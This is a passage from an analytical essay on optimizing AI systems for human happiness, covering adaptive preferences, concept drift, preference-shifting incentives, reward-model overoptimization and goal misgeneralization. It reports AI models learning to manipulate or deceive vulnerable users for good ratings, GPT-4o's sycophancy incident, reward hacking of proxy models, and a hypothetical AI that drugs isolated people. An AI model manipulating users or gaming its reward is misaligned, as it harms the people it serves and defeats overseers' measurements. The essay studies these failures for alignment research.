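### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have worried about a related kind of adaptation, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's account, an *adaptive preference* forms when a lack of options changes what someone wants without their noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

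The economist Amartya Sen used a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, to show how this could affect measures of welfare. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were especially deprived. Some of the widows may have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer, which would have changed what they reported rather than what they wanted. In either case, a system that relied on these answers would have sent most of its help to the men.

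Martha Nussbaum describes the process in reverse in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met severely malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, that had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this before a government programme arrived. Afterwards they saw their situation as a wrong that someone could put right, and began to demand better conditions.

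That programme probably lowered the women's satisfaction with their lives, at least at first. A system that maximized satisfaction would have had a reason to keep the programme out, and to create conditions like those in the village, since someone with few options and no idea of better ones can be easy to satisfy.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences people form by adapting to their circumstances are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person endorses them. Someone who will never play professional football, for example, is better off wanting something else. But endorsement is a less reliable test when the influence that changed the preference can also change what the person endorses.

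### Blue dots and rarer unhappiness

People's concepts can also shift because the things around them become more or less common. In the first experiment in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students each looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After the first 200, blue dots became rarer for some students. By the last 200, these students were calling dots blue that they would have rejected at the start. Students who kept seeing the same mixture judged the dots as before.

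The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they told them to be consistent and paid them for it, and when the change was sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complicated concepts. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, participants judged neutral faces as threatening more often. When unethical proposals became rare in a series of 240 research proposals, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

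None of these experiments involved happiness, but the same shift could affect a system that tries to increase it. If the system makes misery rare, raters may start to call slightly bored people "unhappy". The system would then find about as many unhappy people as before, and would intervene in lives that nobody would once have asked it to change. If a harmful system makes good days rare, raters may start to label an uneventful evening "happy", which would hide part of the harm.

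When clear examples of a concept become rare, sometimes the concept should widen and sometimes it shouldn't. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. The same applies to unhappiness. A society that has ended famine may be right to worry more about loneliness, but a system that removes every trace of boredom may have gone too far.

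Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports that an overrepresentation of thin bodies can change what counts as a normal weight for women. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that researchers found this shift in judgements of women's bodies but not men's, so it may depend on what people have learned from their culture.

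In other tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot results with many studies, mostly of visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, telling people after each judgement whether they were right can affect which way they shift. This kind of feedback requires a correct answer, which researchers have for coloured dots and cancerous cells but often lack for borderline cases of happiness. In those cases, they can't use it to keep the concept from shifting.

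A machine's concept may change differently from the raters'. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, then tested it on a sequence in which one category was rare. It correctly identified only 61% of the rare items and almost never put a common item in the rare category. The network had narrowed the rare category, whereas people in Levari's experiments widened it. If a happiness classifier behaved like this network when unhappiness became rare, it would miss mild unhappiness just as raters were becoming more sensitive to it.

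### Whose preferences should judge

When a person's idea of happiness changes, a system has to decide which version to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this decision mathematically. In the usual model of a system that learns from rewards, the system's actions change the state of the world and one fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect the person's evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

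Suppose the system acts over H steps. Three natural ways to add up the rewards are:

- initial preferences: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- current preferences: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- final preferences: Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is the system's action. The sums cover the same events and differ only in which version of the person judges them.

In an invented example, Nadia has just retired, and a system can choose one of three plans for her next year. At first she believes that a happy life is one of achievement. On the first plan, the system gets her to take on a demanding project. At the start she would rate each half-year of it at 9, but after six months the pressure has changed her mind and she rates each half-year at −5. On the second, she carries on with her ordinary life and always rates each half-year at 6. On the third, an AI companion fills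 her days. At the start she would rate each half-year of this at 2, but after six months she no longer misses other people and rates each half-year at 9.

| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding project | **9 + 9 = 18** | 9 − 5 = 4 | −5 − 5 = −10 |
| Ordinary life | 6 + 6 = 12 | **6 + 6 = 12** | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| AI companion | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 9 = 11 | **9 + 9 = 18** |

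Each standard leads to a different choice of year. The result for current preferences also depends on how long the plan lasts. If it lasts six months longer, the companion scores 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 and ordinary life scores 18. The system then has a reason to change Nadia's preferences, because the high scores in the later months more than make up for the low score in the early ones.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for simple cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that serves current preferences will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates being shown them at −100 at first, but at 100 once he believes them. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist becomes worthwhile from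 the third step.

Using initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that tries to satisfy this initial preference changes his preferences by pushing him into writing poetry, and keeps him at it after he has come to hate it.

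They compared eight standards in all:

| Standard | Which preferences count | Main weakness, according to Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those at the start | Locks in old preferences and can still reward influence |
| Current | Those at each moment | Often rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those at the end | Gives the system almost a free hand to influence people |
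| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained current | Those at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Short-sighted | Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less useful and still allows some influence |
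| Privileged | One version that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead people away from it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The last standard accepts a plan only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system, then applies the Pareto rule to the remaining plans. If Nadia would have an ordinary life without the system, her initial preferences rule out the companion. Because she later dislikes the project, it is ruled out too, leaving only ordinary life, unless by then she rates ordinary life even lower than the project.

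Carroll and colleagues conclude that every standard either risks harmful influence or is too cautious, and that there may be no definitive account of the best action when preferences change. Their examples are tiny and assume that the system already knows every version of the person's preferences. They point out that this makes the result more worrying, because a real system would have the same problem and would also have to guess those preferences.

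### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post for a user, already act on people whose tastes can change. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained to maximize total clicks over time in effect serves the user's current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Such a system can get more clicks by making users more predictable or easier to please.

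Making the system short-sighted removes some of this incentive but can make other problems worse. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and three colleagues proposed predicting a recommender's influence before releasing it. They used records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' preferences respond to recommendations. They then penalized recommenders that moved preferences too far from a baseline they considered safe, such as how the preferences would have changed anyway. In their tests, the penalized recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. The users were simulated,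 so the tests can't show how much real recommenders change people.

Experiments with real users have had mixed results. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' well-being rose slightly, and they used Facebook less afterward, which suggests that using Facebook had created some of their demand for it. But deactivation removed friends' messages and news as well as the recommendations. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) changed only the ranking, by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Neither experiment measured whether people's idea of happiness had changed.

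### Four weeks with a friendly AI

An AI companion could have a more direct influence, because it takes part in the person's social life. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that tested this with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, which meant showing emotion, joking, confiding in users and acting as though it cared about them. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings, from cold and formal to very warm.

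The trial measured liking and wanting separately, following Berridge's distinction between the pleasure a reward gives and the motivation to seek it. Participants rated how engaging and likeable each conversation was, which measured liking. The main measure of wanting was how sad they felt each week that the conversations had finished. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, in points on a 0–100 scale.

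| Measure | Average difference, warm minus cold | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose at every setting, and faster at warmer ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell at every setting, and faster at warmer ones |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
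| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |

After four weeks, the warm AI had made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. It improved their mood just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Rewarding a system for first impressions would therefore have favored a warm personality, even though rewarding it for users' emotional health would not have.

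Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of individual participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm AI instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who talked to a warm AI about their feelings instead of a cold one about politics.

I would not treat all of these people as dependent on the AI. Sadness at the end of a week's conversations is only a rough measure of wanting, and most of the average rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Small random changes in the ratings would also put some people in the "wanting more, liking less" group. The behavioural evidence is weaker too, because although 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, the warm settings did not produce more goodbyes on average than the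 cold ones.

Talking to a warm AI made people more likely to want one later. This is stronger evidence of a loop, because the comparison was randomized and accounted for what people wanted beforehand. In a separate study of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no such effect a month later, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

The trial didn't test whether anyone's idea of happiness had changed, and its closest finding is the shift from "tool" to "friend". Many lists of what makes up a happy life include friendship. If someone starts to count the AI as a friend, a system using such a list could record that their life has improved even though they have no more human company than before.

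Longer relationships may change people's views further. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes interviews with people in China who considered themselves in intimate relationships with conversational AIs. Those involved for more than ten months reported that the boundary between virtual and real relationships had blurred or shifted, and some described their bond as an actual partnership. But people who are disappointed by an AI partner presumably leave sooner, so these interviews can't show how often long use has this effect.

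### Preventing influence without preventing growth

The simplest remedy is to fix the concept of happiness at a certain date. Engineers would keep the original clips and labels and judge every later life by them, so that people whose standards the system had changed couldn't alter the goal. They would have to rely on the stored labels, since Levari's participants couldn't keep their concept of blue steady even when paid to. But the labels would splinter in new situations, and people would then have to interpret them.

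They would also have to choose the date at which to fix the concept. If they had fixed it with the help of the widows near Calcutta, the system would have gone on treating serious deprivation as tolerable. Homer's contemporaries would have fixed happiness as confidently as they held their views about honour. Derek's case shows that a system with a fixed goal can still change people while pursuing it.

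Penalizing induced shifts is more flexible because it lets people's ideas keep developing for other reasons. Engineers would need to estimate how those ideas would have changed without the system, which they could do by randomly leaving some people out of a trial. However, the penalty applies to good influences as well as bad ones. Teachers and therapists are supposed to change how people think, and the programme in Andhra Pradesh would have incurred a large penalty.

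Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula of this kind can avoid the problem. They pair the example about Bob with one in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She is tired and doesn't want the nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more. Most people would be more sympathetic to the trainer than to the conspiracy theories, but the numbers in the two examples are the same, so any formula that uses only these numbers has to treat them alike. The cases differ in facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the new beliefs are true.

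Removing the system's incentive to influence people avoids the worst cases, in which it searches for ways to change them. But the AI in Kirk's trial changed participants' demand even though it wasn't rewarded for making them sad to leave or keen to have another companion, and the researchers held its personality fixed. A happiness system with no incentive to change anyone could do the same to millions of people.

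Whether a change is growth must therefore depend partly on how it came about. It helps to ask whether the person agreed in advance to that kind of change. Someone who starts therapy has usually asked for help in thinking differently, but downloading a companion for a dull evening isn't a request to stop missing one's friends. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent this agreement, because its reward functions score what happens, not changes in preferences. They suggest extending it to include such meta-preferences, which Armstrong also wants a system to use.

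Requiring prior consent is too strict as a general rule, though. The women in Andhra Pradesh couldn't have asked for a programme whose purpose was to show them what they lacked. Their change looks like growth because they learned something true, gained options, and could still decide that the old arrangements had been acceptable. The companion user who no longer wants human company has probably lost options, since neglected friendships are hard to revive. Another check is to remove the influence for a few months and ask again. If Nadia still prefers the companion after a summer with her family, her preference deserves more weight than if she gives it up within a week.

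In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024), one of Carroll's co-authors, described a hypothetical case in which all these checks would be difficult. A system learns to maximize experienced happiness and eventually develops "rosy-eyed glasses" that make the world seem wonderful. Dragan presented the glasses as something people wouldn't want, then added that maybe they would. People wearing the glasses would probably endorse them, and people who had never worn them would be judging something they had not experienced.

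A system could at least keep the answers of people who have lived with it separate from those of people who haven't. If the two groups label the old clips differently, they may mean different things by "happy", and averaging their answers would hide the conflict, just as it can with raters from different countries. Keeping the groups separate requires some people the system hasn't affected. Engineers could easily arrange that during a trial, but it would be very hard once nearly everyone used the system or lived among people who did.

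## Whether the methods survive strong optimization

The same mistake in a reward for happiness does far more damage in a system that can search through billions of possible lives than in one that can offer someone only three. A wide search finds lives that really are better, but it also finds lives whose scores are too high, and picking the top score doesn't distinguish between them.

### Choosing the best of many options

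Suppose a system ranks possible lives by felt pleasure, but the person cares about life evaluation. Across the available lives, each score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two scores have a correlation of r, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. For a life with a pleasure score of x, the average life evaluation is:

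E[life evaluation | pleasure = x] = r x

So if the system picks the most pleasant of n lives, that life's evaluation will on average be r times its pleasure score.

When r = 0.9, the most pleasant of 10 lives has an average pleasure score of 1.54, and so an average life evaluation of 1.38. With 1,000 lives, these rise to 3.24 and 2.92. The larger search roughly doubles the shortfall, from 0.15 to 0.32, but still leaves the person much better off.

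The person may also care about something that conflicts slightly with pleasure. If its correlation with pleasure is −0.2, its average score is −0.31 when the system searches 10 lives and −0.65 when it searches 1,000. The loss keeps growing slowly as the system searches more lives.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a similar rule for a measured score that equals the real score plus independent noise. If the noise averages 0, then:

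E[real | measured] = mean + (measured − mean) × Var(real) / (Var(real) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance. A correlation of 0.9 makes the last fraction 0.81, so on average 81% of any apparent gain is real. If noise of this kind were the only problem, the real score would always rise with the measured one. In the experiments, the real score rose at first and then fell, so something else must also have been going wrong.

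### When the correlation breaks

Now suppose that one life in 10,000 consists of permanent brain stimulation and scores 10 for pleasure and −10 for life evaluation. Including such lives lowers the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.88, so engineers checking a random sample would probably not notice them. But a wide search will find them and always rank them above ordinary lives.

| Lives searched | Chance that the search includes a stimulated life | Average life evaluation without such lives | Average life evaluation with them |
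|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 3.9 | −10.0 |

A team that compared only searches of 10 and 100 lives would conclude that searching harder makes people better off. The system's score would keep rising as the search grew, and would be highest when the person was worst off.

The −10 is an assumption, and a broken correlation needn't lead to a result that bad. If the stimulated life had an average evaluation of 0, the last figure in the table would be about 0. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this milder version in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Two goals may agree within a small set of options, but extreme optimization searches a much larger set. If the goals are unrelated there, we should expect the option that scores perfectly on the wrong goal to be only average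 on the right one, and the average arrangement of matter in the universe is worthless to someone who cares about people.

Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that a goal has to be exactly right, because it doesn't explain when or why the correlation breaks. He also points out that the argument would apply to people. Some of his friends would happily live in an experience machine, which Yudkowsky considers a ruinous mistake about value. If every small difference between goals were disastrous under strong optimization, then strongly optimizing for one person's idea of happiness would be disastrous by most other people's. That could be true, but it is a reason to look for evidence about which differences matter.

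### What a worst-case guarantee needs

The worst-case rule should reject the stimulated life if some reading gives it a low score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, state the condition for this to work: at least one of the candidates must not overestimate the real reward. Write R*(a) for the real value of option a and Rᵢ(a) for its score under candidate i. If the condition holds for every option, then:

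min over i of Rᵢ(a) ≤ R*(a)

The real value is then at least as high as the lowest score. If ordinary life has a lowest score of 5, and the system replaces it only with a life whose lowest score is above 5, the new life's real value must also be above 5. This holds however many options the system searches, and nobody has to know which candidate gave the lowest score. All the scores must be on a common scale, however.

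The guarantee therefore depends on *coverage*. It holds if at least one candidate reading of "happy" is acceptable even for the strange lives that a wide search finds, though it could also hold if different candidates were acceptable for different options. Every candidate already fits the labelled clips, so the clips can't show whether the candidates provide this coverage.

If all the candidates make the same mistake, the guarantee fails. Suppose each candidate's score is the real value plus an error of its own, eᵢ, and an error s that they all share. The lowest score is:

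R*(a) + s + min over i of eᵢ

Taking the minimum gives some protection against the readings' separate errors but does not reduce the error they all share. If a life of artificial euphoria scores 9, 10 and 10 under three readings, the worst-case rule treats it as a 9, even if people who understood it fully would give it a 2.

Averaging has the same weakness. If five candidates each correlate at 0.9 with the real value and their errors are independent, their average correlates at about 0.98. If half of the error variance is shared, the average reaches only about 0.94, and adding more candidates cannot raise it above 0.95.

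### Optimizing against a stand-in for people

Nobody has run these tests on human happiness, but researchers have done something similar with language models. Companies often train a *reward model* to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, then optimize a language model to get high scores from it. The reward model is a learned concept of a good reply, much as the happiness classifier is a learned concept of a happy person.

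Having people judge millions of replies would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" models on the rest. They then optimized against a proxy, using either *best-of-n*, which generates n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself. They checked the results with the gold model.

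With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score mostly kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the optimized system's replies differ from the original system's. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

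The formula implies that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If choosing the best of 100 gave the highest gold score, choosing the best of about 5 million would be no better than choosing at random, assuming the formula still held at that distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. A penalty on KL divergence, which resembles Armstrong's penalty for unfamiliar situations, had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model.

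The experiment omits some of the ways that optimizing for happiness could go wrong. The gold model always returns a definite score, whereas people may have no settled view of an unfamiliar life. Gao and colleagues say that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that their formulas may fail for systems that are.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. GPT-4 judged the models' replies to be worse after too much optimization, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the decline well. Correcting for length didn't help and may have made things worse.

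### Ensembles and the errors they share

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task. Coste and colleagues tested whether scoring each reply by the lowest score that any model in an ensemble gave it would prevent the fall. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their results came from proxies with 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, differing only in the order of the examples and the random settings of the final layer. In some tests, they deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, because people often disagree about which reply is better.

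One study compared three ways of combining proxies: the worst-case rule, the plain average, and a rule that subtracts a penalty when the proxies disagree. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 replies, ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than single proxies when the labels were correct and up to about 75% higher when a quarter were wrong. The gold score never fell under the worst-case rule or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall under the average when some labels were wrong.

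Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced the fall but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced its performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less encouraging results for cautious rules. Two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, used preferences from human raters. The third was writing summaries that were factually consistent with news articles. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size.

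The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models from different starting points picked different replies as the best of 16 more than half the time. This disagreement, an example of reward splintering, grew as optimization continued.

Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from different starting points. For the largest models on the Reddit task, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original system's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with a shared starting point and 85.3% for a typical single model. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. The worst-case rule generally did worse than the average and the other rules tested, but did slightly better for smaller models on the Reddit task.

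Eisenstein and colleagues also encountered the zero-point problem. Labels that compare two replies to the same question determine only the difference between their scores, so each reward model can add its own constant to every reply's score. This makes the lowest score across the models meaningless, so the researchers had to change the training to pull each pair of scores towards a total of zero.

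They then looked for mistakes that every member of an ensemble made:

| Task | Effect of optimizing against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | About half the replies became lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries doubled in length |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | The longest sequence copied from the post also doubled |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
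| Factual news summaries | Fewer of them contained numbers |

The lists are the most worrying case for a happiness system. They made up about 8% of both the replies raters preferred and the replies they rejected, so engineers who checked the labels for a suspicious preference would have found none. Raters did slightly prefer longer summaries, and optimization turned that into a very strong preference.

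Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles indicate uncertainty well in borderline cases but are often overconfident about examples far from the training data, where all the members can extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. A happiness system would need its interpretations of happiness to differ most for lives unlike any that people have lived, which is where these ensembles are least reliable.

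ACE and similar methods may do better because they train their classifiers to disagree instead of relying on random differences between them. However, this helps only with features that sometimes occur separately in the unlabelled data.

### Newer reward models and the value of more data

Later researchers have tried to make ensembles cheaper and more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model made from several specialized parts, reviews this work. Some researchers put several small output layers on one shared network. Others give each member its own small set of adjustments throughout the network, which in one comparison worked better against reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward. Sharing a network saves money, but Eisenstein's results suggest that it also makes shared errors more likely.

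More labels also help, but less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate the most that a system can gain from M comparisons. In their model, the real values of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain over the original system is at most:

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

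K is the KL divergence the engineers allow, and p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million comparisons raise the limit only to 5.4. The limit also applies to search methods such as best-of-n, where K grows roughly with log n. To get the full benefit of searching a thousand times as many replies, engineers eventually need about a thousand times as many comparisons.

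Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), then searched up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new questions. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score at any search size. These peaks grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, and the fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Growth with log M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns.

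The theory is also optimistic in one respect, because it covers how much information labels provide about the replies but leaves out features, such as length, that mislead every proxy in the same direction. So even without shared errors, a modest increase in the quality of the best option can require an enormous number of labels.

### Training on users' approval

The closest thing in use to Armstrong's "I'm happy with that interaction" button is the thumbs-up that users give a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on such feedback from simulated users in realistic settings, including therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings.

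In some tests, only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Average behaviour would therefore look fine, much as the rare stimulated lives barely changed the overall correlation. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

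Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, but a milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released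 it anyway. It had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The account does show that people can approve of individual replies from a system they would reject after seeing its general behavior. The testers who felt uneasy had noticed a conflict between two interpretations of "a good reply", and the company gave more weight to the one it could measure.

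### Whether the intended reading is easy to find

The evidence so far suggests that the list of candidates matters more than the rule for combining them. Armstrong agrees, and says on AXRP that once a system hesitates between videos of happy people and actual happy people, most of the problem is solved.

He expects the intended reading to be simple enough to find, but he has not proved it. He says that "at least if we don't change the world too much", engineers could rule out the reading that merely captures the reward signal, and the next strongest candidate would be close to what people want. He gives 40% odds that a formula could identify such signal-capturing readings clearly enough to set them aside. But a strong optimizer does change the world a great deal. Even if "actual happy people" is the second simplest reading of the clips, that reading can still leave open whether someone with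 an electrode and no friends counts as happy.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts offers a reason for hope in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Human faces are complicated, and nobody could write down everything that makes a picture look like one. Yet image generators that learned from photographs produce convincing faces, without omitting essential features such as noses. If learned concepts are usually this close to their targets, a learned concept of happiness might not omit anything essential either. Carlsmith also cites her objection that Yudkowsky's examples of small but fatal changes to human values, such as removing boredom or consciousness, are rather specific.

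Critics reply that an image generator produces pictures that resemble typical photographs, rather than searching for the picture that looks most like a face. To imitate strong optimization, one would search for the picture that gets the highest score from a network that detects faces. One critic predicted that the result would look bizarre and inhuman, but hadn't tried it. The same critic expected a generator to start producing strange pictures if it kept training after the network that scores its pictures had stopped learning. That would resemble a happiness system that keeps improving its plans after people have stopped labelling them.

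A defender of Grace answered that her example concerns what a network can learn, and that nobody has shown that safety requires a judge that can withstand unlimited search. That seems fair. The face example is good evidence that a system can learn a complicated concept from examples, but the reward-model experiments are good evidence that searching for the highest score can still go wrong. Which matters more depends on how the system uses its concept. A quantilizer choosing among fairly ordinary lives would be more like the image generator, while a system looking for the happiest possible life would be more like the search for the most facelike picture.

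### Understanding happiness and pursuing it

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, raises a different difficulty in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He describes two AIs that behave identically in training, where they tell jokes, buy people flowers and listen when someone needs to talk. The first is trying to make people happy but has the wrong concept of happiness. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and drugs them with opiates. The second was never trying to make people happy. Its mixture of other goals, such as acquiring energy and memory, happened to produce kind behaviour in training. With more power, it pursues those goals and produces very little happiness of any kind.

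Soares argues that these failures need different solutions. Engineers have to give the AI a concept that matches theirs even in extreme cases to prevent the first, and make it pursue one particular concept at all to prevent the second. Concept extrapolation addresses the first failure directly. It could supply a good reward for training the second AI, but that doesn't guarantee that the AI will adopt the reward as a goal.

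*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives small examples of systems that competently pursue the wrong goal despite correct feedback. In one, a simulated agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training it can follow an expert that knows the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points with nearly every visit. It could observe these losses, but it had learned to follow its partner rather than to find the right order.

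Another agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could collect shields for protection, but they earned nothing. Its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. The reward was unambiguous, and the agent had collected enough apples in training to learn what earned points. Longer training episodes, which included times without monsters, fixed the problem.

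Some readers of Soares's post doubted that his two cases were distinct. One argued that both AIs had ended up with the wrong goal, and that the difference between a single wrong concept and a mixture of goals was a matter of degree. Another thought the first case was a mistake in the reward, since an AI that drugs people may be doing what it was rewarded for. The boundary may well be blurred, but the distinction is still useful to engineers. If a happiness system goes wrong, they need to know whether to improve its list of readings or the training meant to make it act on one.

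### What language models can settle

Today's language models can explain why drugging isolated people isn't a way to make them happy, and Soares credited GPT-4 with this ability in 2023. This ability settles part of the old dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, because it shows that a system can learn much of the everyday concept of happiness from text without first becoming powerful enough to take over the world. It also makes Armstrong's task easier, because engineers could ask a language model for possible readings of "happy" and would almost certainly get at least one better than smiles or clicks.

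Soares answers that an AI's understanding of a word can differ from its goal, even if people use the same word for both. If engineers reward a system when people seem happy and separately teach it to explain happiness, what it pursues could differ greatly from what it explains. The sycophantic GPT-4o could very probably have explained why flattering someone in a crisis might harm them, but it still flattered users.

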